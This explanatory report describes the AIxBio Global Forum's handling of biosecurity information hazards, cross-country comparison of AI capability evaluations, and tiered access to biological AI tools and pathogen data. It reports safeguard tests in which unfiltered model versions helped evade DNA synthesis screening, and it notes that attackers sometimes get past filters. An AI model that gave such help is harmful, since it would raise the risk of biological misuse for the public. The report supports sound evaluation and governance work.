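# The AIxBio Global Forum and the sharing of information on AI-enabled biological misuse

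## What the Forum is and why sharing is hard for it

The AIxBio Global Forum is an international group of AI developers, life scientists, policymakers and specialists in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse of biology. "AIxBio" is the group's shorthand for the use of AI in the life sciences. Its members work on the risk that AI for engineering living systems will help someone accidentally or deliberately release a harmful biological agent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation founded in 2001 by former US senator Sam Nunn and media owner Ted Turner, convenes the Forum.

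The Forum's members analyse risks, develop safeguards (measures that prevent or limit misuse, such as a filter on chatbot requests) and publish recommendations, but the Forum cannot compel anyone to act. Most of their work is therefore sharing information, some of which would be as useful to an attacker as to a colleague.

### From a proposal to three working groups

NTI began working on AI after two decades of work on biology. In 2004 it funded a US National Academies study that named seven kinds of experiment that need careful review before they begin. NTI credits the study with shaping US oversight of dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. A later NTI initiative produced software for synthesis screening, in which DNA providers check orders and customers to catch dangerous sequences.

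The idea of a forum on AI came from a report that NTI published in 2023. In January 2024, NTI gathered specialists to outline the new body because, in its view, no international organisation was coordinating work on the problem. The first meeting took place online on 10 and 11 April 2024. According to NTI, more than 25 people took part, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the US. Participants also wanted to include countries without advanced AI. One said that the benefits require investment but the risks will come without any.

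That June, at a meeting in Cambridge in the UK, NTI presented a white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, on how the Forum should run. The paper compares seven organisations, including the World Economic Forum and the UN's civil aviation agency. NTI liked the aviation agency's standing with governments but noted that it takes about two years to agree a standard, and thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI. NTI favoured an independent body that could move quickly and would have its own staff within two to three years. In September 2026 NTI was still convening the Forum.

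The Forum now has more than 25 members. NTI's web page *AIxBio Global Forum* lists the 19 who wished to make their participation known. They include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, the research institute RAND, the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, Tianjin University, the United Services Institution of India, a Nigerian centre for the genomics of infectious disease and a university in Jordan.

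Smaller working groups do the technical work and pass their results to the full Forum for discussion. Two of them first met in September and October 2024, with more than 50 experts across the two sessions. According to Nikki Teran, a consultant who wrote up the sessions for NTI, one group focused on biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. Its members discussed managed access (giving a tool only to validated users), checks on a tool's inputs and outputs, and a standard record of how someone made a design, which a DNA provider could read when an order comes in. The other group tracks new capabilities and the risks they bring. A third, on how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities, started in summer 2026.

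The Forum's most regular publication is the *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a survey of the field that NTI issues every six months. For each scan, NTI consults 10 to 20 experts, reads the published literature, and looks about three years ahead. The group that tracks capabilities also reviews the scans.

### The July 2025 statement

In July 2025 the AIxBio Global Forum set out its common view of the danger in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. The signatories describe three risks.

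The signatories worry first that AI could give a malicious person knowledge and troubleshooting help that used to require years of training, making an attempt faster and more likely to succeed. They also worry that biological AI tools might design pathogens worse than any found in nature or any that people could devise with present knowledge. They call the timing uncertain but think this could become feasible "within the next few years" if safeguards do not keep up. Their last worry is that AI could help a biological agent evade outbreak detection, resist medicines or get past synthesis screening, and that visibly weak defences make biological weapons look more worth having.

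The evidence for these is uneven. On lower barriers, Teran's summary of the Forum's spring 2026 horizon scan reports that AI did not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory tasks, though it substantially improved people's performance in computational biology. The weakening of defences is better documented. Researchers have shown that AI can redesign harmful proteins so that screening software misses them, and a joint effort to fix this has closed much, but not all, of the gap. The higher ceiling is still mostly a forecast, and the signatories acknowledge that building an engineered virus from an AI design is not trivial.

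Forty people signed at first, and the web version, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, now lists 43. They include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who work on AI in Beijing. All signed as individuals. Only Anjali Gopal of Anthropic gives a leading AI developer as her affiliation. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind is a named member of the Forum but did not sign. So the signatories include almost no one from the companies that hold most of the information about how people misuse AI models.

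The signatories make a general call for governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance, technical safeguards and "other approaches", without setting a deadline or assigning specific tasks to anyone. The following month, NTI took the statement, under the title *A Call to Action* (2025), to a side event in Geneva during talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

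More specific requests came from NTI alone, in the announcement *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. They are easy to mistake for part of the statement, but the signatories did not sign them. NTI recommends that:

- governments and private funders pay for research on safeguards for biological AI tools and other new capabilities;
- funders of life science take biosafety and biosecurity into account when they choose what to support;
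- governments spread good practice, once it exists, through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

Neither the statement nor NTI's list includes a request for AI companies to share reports of misuse with each other, governments or the public. That is a large omission for a group whose purpose is to build a shared understanding of the risk. A company that catches someone seeking help with a pathogen has evidence that no test can provide about AI lowering the barriers to biological misuse.

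### What makes true information dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information is true, correcting the facts cannot remove the hazard, as it might with misinformation.

Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because knowing that something is possible may be enough to guide a well-prepared reader. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already published. An attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and an expert who warns about the worst one shortens that search.

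Public attention to biological weapons has led others to pursue them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that when Western powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that they must be useful and began its own programme. Al-Qaeda took up the subject after hearing American officials worry about it. The Forum's 2025 statement also carries some attention hazard, since it tells any reader that eminent scientists think AI-designed pathogens may soon be feasible. The statement describes only broad kinds of harm, which reduces the hazard but does not remove it.

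Lewis and colleagues, including Piers Millett, who is now a Forum member, argue that biosecurity rules developed around materials, such as stocks of pathogens and toxins, and are poorly suited to information. No clear line separates safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Information about how a common drug works, for example, is harmless until somebody uses it to make a microbe resistant. The decision to release information therefore depends largely on who is likely to read it and on the answers to a handful of questions.

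Lewis and colleagues want to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers, so they compare worst cases. In 2013 scientists reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. At worst, a sophisticated group might have made a terror weapon from it, while open data would have sped up work on a remedy, so Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure. They are warier about a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers, who wanted to control mouse populations, reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the worst case is a smallpox virus that escapes the vaccine, and publishing requires much stronger reasons.

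*Who already has it?* Information adds to the danger only to the extent that it goes beyond what is widely available, and one piece matters less while many others are missing. Publishing an easy result makes little difference to the few highly skilled attackers who would probably find it themselves, but it removes a hurdle for a large number of unskilled ones who might never find it. This makes "it is already public" a weaker defence than it sounds. The answer also changes over time, because a technique that is expensive today may be cheap in a few years.

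Sharing a less detailed version can also cause problems. The botulinum researchers left the toxin's sequence out of their published findings as a precaution, so few laboratories could work on a treatment. When others finally obtained the bacterial strains, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The alarm had been mistaken, and the secrecy had probably prolonged it.

*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) compares flaws in synthesis screening with ordinary software bugs. A security researcher who finds a bug usually tells the vendor and sets a deadline for publishing it. The US cybersecurity agency may publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a repair exists. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor, which makes sense because the vendor can nearly always issue a repair. A biological weakness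 may have no repair in 45 days, or ever, and people cannot avoid it the way software users can switch to another operating system. One person can also publish the weakness even if everyone else who knows about it would rather keep it secret. Millett concludes that disclosure "need not be binary", because the finder can tell only the toolmakers and officials who need to know.

Trying to keep research secret too late is often worse than not trying at all. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended against publishing experiments that had made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, but one of the scientists had already presented the work at a conference, and the dispute drew more attention to it. Lewis and colleagues want scientists to think about publication before they begin an experiment. When the hazard is unclear they lean towards caution, because underestimating a catastrophe is worse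 than overestimating one. This is a good argument, but it is weaker than it seems because the hazard of nearly every new result in this field is unclear. Someone who applied the rule without exception would have withheld the botulinum data too.

### The case for openness

People cannot defend against a danger they don't know about. The Australian government favoured publishing the mousepox result partly because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. The paper also showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, and prompted work on drugs. Supporters of the bird flu research similarly argued that health agencies need to know which changes to look for in wild viruses.

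Openness also lets outsiders check what insiders tell them. Bostrom's paper mostly catalogues the harms of knowledge, but it also says that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so tend to see danger in publication. The botulinum alarm lasted until other laboratories could test it. Teran reports that companies increasingly build their biological AI models on closed datasets, and outsiders may find it harder to see what those models can do.

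Leaving countries out of the sharing also causes problems. NTI wrote in its white paper that a handful of mostly Western countries had led the governance of AI so far, while the consequences of misuse would cross every border. A government that has never seen the evidence for a rule has little reason to trust it, and may suspect that its rivals wrote the rule to hold it back. Nathan Paxton argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that China could see its exclusion from a powerful dual-use technology as a threat, whatever assurances Washington gives, and could also revise its view of American intentions on biological weapons. His September 2026 commentary discusses the first cases of possible bioweapons-related misuse that Anthropic had documented. He reasons from a general theory of how states misread each other and offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. Still, some Chinese experts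 want to be involved. In February 2026 the Chinese arms control association CACDA and NTI issued the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which was separate from the Forum's work and calls for joint international assessment of biological risks, including those from AI.

Bostrom also suggests that the best reason for uncompromising openness may itself be one of his information hazards, the risk of wearing away norms of honest inquiry. He argues that these norms are fragile and that each convenient exception makes the next one easier.

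Few of these arguments for sharing information require telling everyone. A drug developer can be warned privately, and an independent examiner can check a company's claim under a confidentiality agreement. Trust between countries is harder to achieve this way, because any arrangement for telling a few people excludes others, who are likely to be those with the most reason to be suspicious.

### Hazards in the Forum's own work

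Under the heading "Avoiding Information Hazards", NTI's 2024 white paper describes a "key challenge" for the Forum: members need to be open to bring countries in and build norms, but also need to keep hazardous information away from people who would misuse it. NTI expected hazards to arise in three places.

Members may identify biological hazards, in conversation or in a document. This is a clear example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since a list of the threats that most worry leading specialists also gives ideas to people who want to cause harm. Members may also show each other worrying outputs from AI models. A real output is the most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, but a sufficiently good example contains the dangerous information itself. A description such as "the model gave correct advice on a sensitive step" is safer to circulate, but a sceptic cannot check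 it.

The last place is the detail of how safeguards work, which NTI noted that developers may regard as proprietary. A company that has spent money on a filter does not want to give the results to a competitor, a risk Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard. An attacker could also use the same details to learn what the filter looks for and infer what it misses.

The two reasons for secrecy call for different remedies. A confidentiality agreement may satisfy a company's lawyers, but it does not prevent leaks, and damages will not make a filter work again after its details have leaked. Vetting recipients addresses the risk from attackers, but in a forum of AI developers, the people who pass most easily are competitors. Outsiders also cannot tell which reason is behind a refusal to share. The risk of helping terrorists is a more respectable reason to give than the risk of helping rivals,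 and a company can give it in good faith when both risks are real.

The white paper contains no rule for any of this. NTI left members to reach a shared understanding of how to handle hazardous information at the Forum's first meetings, and wrote only that the Forum would have to "establish practices for sharing."

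## Comparing safety tests across countries without exchanging secrets

In summer 2026 NTI wrote information-sharing practices into the charter of the Forum's Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice. NTI runs the group with Concordia AI. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, gives technical advice. Participants come from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that design or run such tests. AI companies use the results to decide whether to strengthen safeguards or restrict access to a model. When NTI launched the group, it noted that a result from one country may influence a decision in another.

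Governments already have a network for comparing test methods, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are nine countries and the EU, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026 the network issued guidance on automated tests, *Best Practice* (2026). China is not a member, so the Forum's group gives Chinese evaluators a regular exchange with Western evaluators, which the official network does not.

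### Why scores for the same model differ

The group's charter, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, lists many factors besides the model that can affect a test score. Some are part of the system being tested: the model's standing instructions, how much it reasons before answering, the tools it can use, and the safeguards that are switched on. Others are part of the test procedure, such as the choice of tasks, the effort evaluators put into drawing out the model's best performance, the scoring, and the baseline for comparison.

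Suppose two evaluators, one in Britain and one in China, give the same model the same 200 virology questions. The British evaluator sets the model's reasoning effort to "max" and reports a score of 62%. The Chinese evaluator sets it to "high" and reports 54%. Neither mentions the setting. If officials in both countries want stronger safeguards on any model that scores above 60%, they will disagree about whether this one needs them, and each side may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger or playing it down. If both evaluators had reported the setting, the Chinese one could have repeated the test at "max". A new score of 61% would leave a gap of two questions, which could easily be chance. If the score stayed at 54%, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps how the two evaluators marked the answers.

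Something similar happened within one company. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of hard questions, some with images, that SecureBio helped to write. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test to support reasoning settings on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results from both versions. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, the same two models ranked in the opposite order, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable for gaps this small, but a reader with only one set of results might have ranked the two models with some confidence.

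Results from different organisations are harder to compare. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's model on the same test, and Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. SecureBio left out the questions that the model refused to answer, while Anthropic took several of its scores on this group of tests from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. (Anthropic writes on one page of the card that all the evaluations in the section used the final version, and two pages later that some did not.) The three-point gap therefore doesn't show that one model knows more virology than the other.

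Results can even depend on the date of the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests that give a range of models the same 542 prompts and record which ones each model refuses. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%.

Regulators have the same difficulty. According to GovAI's October 2026 report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Better reporting would help by showing when two evaluators used different settings, but it could not establish that two differently designed tests measure the same ability. Where the published evidence does not support a comparison, the Forum's group plans to say so and identify the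 study that would settle the question.

### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well an AI system performs specified tasks. A high score shows what the system can do under test conditions, but evaluators can rule out a dangerous ability from a low score only if the test could detect it and they got the system to do its best.

A safeguard evaluation measures whether particular controls prevent or limit harmful help. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help evading DNA order screening. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, while a version without biological safeguards refused none and scored about 70% on the task. Refusing every request is therefore not evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability.

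An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. The horizon scan's finding about novices in the laboratory must come from such a comparison. Some exercises resemble uplift studies but lack the comparison. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, spend 16 hours planning a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. On every measure, the best team without a plant disease specialist outscored one of the teams that had one, and seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model. But Anthropic describes no team that worked without AI, so the participants could only guess how much the model helped.

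None of these tests measures biological risk. NTI explains that to estimate risk, an analyst also has to specify who the attacker is, where they would use the system and how they would cause harm, and then show that AI removes an obstacle or makes the harm worse. A model that answers every virology question correctly may add little risk if the attacker still lacks materials, laboratory space or practical skill. Evidence that a model can help people recover from failed experiments would be a stronger sign of risk, because that help might get someone past a step where they would otherwise give up.

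### The rules on information

The NTI charter sets these rules for the group:

1. Participants may present or discuss only information that someone has lawfully made public.
2. They must keep their analysis of test methods at a high level, without operational detail.
3. They must not share exact prompts, ways past safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, unpublished technical material, biological protocols or troubleshooting advice, or anything else that could materially increase biological or cyber misuse.
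4. The group's drafts must pass a check against the rules before they circulate. NTI does not specify who does the checking.
5. Participants may repeat what they hear but may not attribute it to a person or organisation, an arrangement known as the Chatham House Rule. Attendance is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the membership list.

The third rule excludes material that the first would allow. Participants may not bring prompts that defeat safeguards, even though many are already on the internet. Lewis and colleagues similarly warn that "it is already public" is a weak defence. NTI also rules out anonymity as a basis for sharing restricted material, so removing names does not make it acceptable to share.

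NTI doesn't explain why it insists on public information, but two reasons seem likely. US export controls generally don't cover published information, so an American evaluator can discuss it with a Chinese one at little legal risk. Companies also have less to fear from competitors, a concern NTI raised in 2024, because participants don't discuss unpublished details of the companies' safeguards at the meetings.

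### What the group plans to publish

NTI expects four initial products:

- a research agenda, with questions such as how scores on capability evaluations relate to the results of uplift studies;
- a classification of evaluations by what they test and what their results can establish;
- a template for reporting results, including the system tested, the procedure, the uncertainty and the decision the result is meant to inform;
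- an exercise in which participants use the same published or hypothetical finding to make decisions about safeguards and release.

The exercise may reveal the most. If two participants disagree about releasing a model, the group will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or tolerate different amounts of risk. Better tests would resolve only disagreements about the evidence.

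Two publications by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, are partial precedents. In 2024 the Forum published a classification of biological evaluations by method and subject. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that a company's public report on a set of test questions include one example, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed.

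NTI has promised to publish the group's findings on methods, its reporting conventions and its research priorities. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any of them. The conventions will be voluntary, and the group will not run or certify tests itself, audit companies or decide whether anyone should release a model.

### What the rules keep out

The rules work well for the problem of mismatched scores. A reasoning setting is of almost no use to an attacker, and a company loses little by reporting it. Evaluators from rival companies and rival states can compare methods without trusting each other, because they share only public information. Chinese evaluators can also help write the reporting conventions, which may make it easier for their government to trust the conventions.

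An evaluator's most valuable knowledge is often private. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio found that one version, with its external biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests about evading DNA screening. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused them all. The version with full safeguards still blocked every request, but attackers sometimes get past filters, so the model's own refusals matter as a second defence. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December.

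Until then, SecureBio could not have mentioned the problem in the group it advises, and a developer elsewhere whose model had a similar weakness would not have heard about it until December. A participant who knows from private testing that a published score is misleading cannot tell the group why. Participants also cannot use the group to pass on a warning about a suspicious user, which is a matter for private sharing of threat intelligence. Because the membership is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the most knowledgeable evaluators are taking part.

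### Reviewing Mythos 5.1 from public evidence

An outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 shows how much can be assessed from public evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having this ability. A model crosses the second, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2.

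Anthropic relied heavily on the judgement of experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time. Two of three chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. Nobody rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. The experts generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, which modestly reduced its confidence in the result.

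The outside reviewers, working only from what Anthropic had published, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. They could confirm that the published results support this conclusion and see how much it depends on a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten. But they could not establish whether Anthropic's tests had shown the model's full ability. In a test of designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours and an allowance of one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The reviewers priced the million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger allowance.

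The system card describes a variant of the test with a longer time limit and two million tokens, in which Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. But Anthropic also gave the model reports of earlier attempts, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra resources. The objection probably does not overturn the finding, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the top human performers on this task, and Anthropic bases its case on the model's poor strategic judgement and lack of original ideas.

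Those weaknesses are the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic published the experts' ratings and a summary of their comments, but the full scenarios are too dangerous to publish. Only a reviewer with private access could examine them and judge whether the ratings were fair. Outsiders helped produce the evidence. SecureBio helped build some of the tests, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs. But the reviewers complained that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of whether all this evidence supports the finding.

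Anthropic has allowed such a check on another subject. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and tried to mark where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. Under SecureBio's rules for publishing after private access, companies may identify confidential business information for redaction but may not hide unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material and states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

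A reviewer with full access would still apply Anthropic's definition of danger. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Next Web article about a separate lapse, reported that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for new weapons. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model could meet the old wording but not the new one, so the reviewers' agreement that Mythos 5.1 stays below CB-2 is less reassuring than it sounds.

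### What another dialogue asks of governments

The INHR/CNAS dialogue asks governments to share more than test methods. Its participants come from China, Russia, the US and ten other countries. They mainly discuss military AI, but a working group on AIxBio met in 2024 and 2025. Fifteen organisations, including Concordia AI and Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, endorse the 20 proposals in INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. CNAS, the American think tank that co-hosts the dialogue, does not make institutional endorsements.

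One proposal, close to the Forum's work, is that governments should develop and share best practice for testing AI models together with the robots and other tools they may control, since testing the model alone could miss what the combination can do. Another is that each government should name an official technical contact for other governments on AIxBio safety and security. The last is permanent international sharing of information about AIxBio threats, partly to support cooperation against terrorism.

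That could include the private findings and warnings that the Forum's group excludes. But the proposal is a single sentence and doesn't cover who would decide what to send, who could receive it or how they would protect it. The US and China would have to agree on these points before either sent the other anything sensitive.

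## Releasing hazardous data and tools to vetted users only

The Forum's evaluators can compare test methods without exchanging anything hazardous. Scientists who have built a hazardous tool or dataset have a harder choice, because their colleagues need the tool or data to check the work and build on it. Managed access lets them share it with vetted users only, instead of publishing it or withholding it from everyone. The checks on users get stricter as the risk rises.

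Biologists already restrict access to some data and tools for other reasons, as Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. The UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on British volunteers, has a committee that checks whether applicants are genuine researchers. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, through a website, but only academic and other noncommercial users may download the model.

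### How NTI's framework works

In January 2026, NTI published a voluntary framework by Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Greg Butchello, who works on the Forum at NTI. They interviewed more than 20 experts and discussed a draft at an online workshop.

A developer starts by judging the tool's risk. A proper assessment would consider what the tool could do for an attacker and how likely the attacker is to succeed, which takes people who know how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck. Most academic developers don't have access to such people, so Carter and Butchello propose a simpler method. The developer compares the tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, then considers three things that raise the risk: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

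The result is a risk level from 1 to 4. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1. A model that its developers trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments is at level 4. There is no scoring formula, so two careful developers could put the same tool at different levels.

The level determines who gets access and how much:

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
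|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The full model includes its code, its training data and its weights (the numbers it learns in training). Someone who has all of these can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, which the developer can never get back. Carter and Butchello would therefore release only level 1 tools openly. The rules for remote use are looser because the developer keeps the model and can watch for unusual requests and refuse to answer them.

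### One tool from start to finish

Suppose a university laboratory in Brazil builds a model for vaccine designers that predicts how well people's existing antibodies will recognise a given variant of a common respiratory virus. The same predictions could help someone look for a more harmful variant, so the tool matches one of the listed scenarios. The laboratory trained the model on data from its own new experiments, which raises the risk, but the model covers only one family of viruses and doesn't design anything. The laboratory chooses level 3, though a stricter assessor might choose level 4 because of the new data.

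A virologist at a small institute in Ghana asks to use the model on the laboratory's servers. She writes from a personal email address because her institute doesn't provide one. The laboratory checks that the address works, looks at the institute's website and accepts her description of her job.

A few months later, she asks to download the model to retrain it on local strains. The laboratory now holds a video call with her, finds her published papers and asks why she needs the download. She signs a licence that forbids her to pass the model on. If the laboratory had chosen level 4, she would also have needed to show that she had a specific project, for example with a grant document or a colleague's confirmation.

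Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those DNA providers make when a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen. Providers often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The difference is reasonable, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it.

### Who runs the checks and who pays

The developer can run the checks or hand them to a platform that hosts many tools. Carter and Butchello give no figures for the cost, but their interviewees mentioned cloud computing, lawyers to draft licences and staff to vet each user. Two American national laboratories expected no difficulty providing these, but smaller organisations expected some. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. In workshop slides posted on the National Academies'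 site as *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), NTI had already asked American government funders to support such platforms.

A drawback of government funding, some interviewees thought, is that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. One interviewee added that some scientists might not want to identify themselves on any platform, in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

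Open release also helps academic careers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees argues that it took years to persuade committees to value open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a managed release as a meaningful contribution. A laboratory that managed access to its tool would also have to maintain the service for years. Carter and Butchello note that most scientific journals and many funders require authors to share data and tools openly, and they want journals to help design alternatives, but they don't address promotion. That is a serious gap in a voluntary scheme, since academic laboratories build many of the tools and have little to gain by joining.

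### Scientists in poorer countries

The virologist in Ghana was given access because someone in Brazil read her explanation. An automatic check for a university email address would have rejected her. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. Their interviewees suggested flexible criteria, human reviewers and free or cheap access for all legitimate users.

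They also argue that managed access can be fairer than open release, because a scientist who lacks the computers to run a free download or the expertise to set it up can still use a hosted tool with a simple interface. This is a good argument for people who only want to use a tool, but a weaker one for those who want to modify it, although some hosted tools let users add their own data. Anyone who relies on a hosted tool can also lose access if the host later decides to withdraw it.

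The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces this problem with its own AI platform. In March 2026 it held a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. According to CEPI, participants stressed that judgements about who is trustworthy must depend on local context. CEPI also wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance. These two aims conflict to some extent. Fixed criteria let rejected applicants see why they were turned down, but they exclude people whose circumstances nobody foresaw. Letting reviewers adapt the criteria to local context can admit those people, but it also leaves room for prejudice. A right of appeal would help with both problems, but Carter and Butchello don't propose one.

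### Restricting the data instead of the tool

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting the data that developers need to build a dangerous tool. *Science* published a short version of the proposal in February 2026. Four of the nine authors also contributed to NTI's framework, so neither proposal is independent support for the other.

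The case for restricting data rests partly on two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left some viral data out of the training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels":

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Providers would manage access and keep logs.
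- Level 2 covers traits that matter for outbreaks in animals. Users would need accredited identities.
- Level 3 covers traits such as how easily viruses spread between people. Users would need approval for what they plan to do.
- Level 4 covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones. Users would also go through screening in advance.

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they bring their code to the data and can take out only results that pass a check. OpenSAFELY already handles health records in England this way, but such systems are unproven for large AI training runs. The Brazilian laboratory's antibody data would probably be at level 3. Other groups could train models on it inside the secure environment, but they might not be allowed to take the trained models out.

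Bloomfield and colleagues want binding rules for private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write them. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision to an independent body. The deadlines and appeals respond to experience at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and applicants have little chance of overturning a refusal.

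Restricting data works better when the data is new, expensive to produce and not yet public. A single decision to restrict it then affects every later model, including models from developers who would ignore NTI's framework. It may also let developers share models more openly, because someone who strips the safeguards from an open model still lacks the data to make it more dangerous. But the proposal covers only new data. If a developer trains a powerful model on data that is already public, only the model itself can still be controlled. Guarding the weights achieves little if the developer publishes the code and training data, unless training is too expensive for others to repeat. Restricting data or weights cannot recall a model that is already publicly available.

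The data levels also depend on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that dangerous abilities come mainly from data on what viruses do, which is scarcer than data on their genetic sequences. This assumption may be wrong, and they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They say the scheme would need revision if models can learn enough that way.

Another objection is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. The Virginia academic argues in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus might have fallen under levels 3 and 4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using research on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during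 a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide without knowing how significant this one would be. An exception that starts automatically when a new human virus appears would be faster, but any data released under it would stay public after the outbreak ended.

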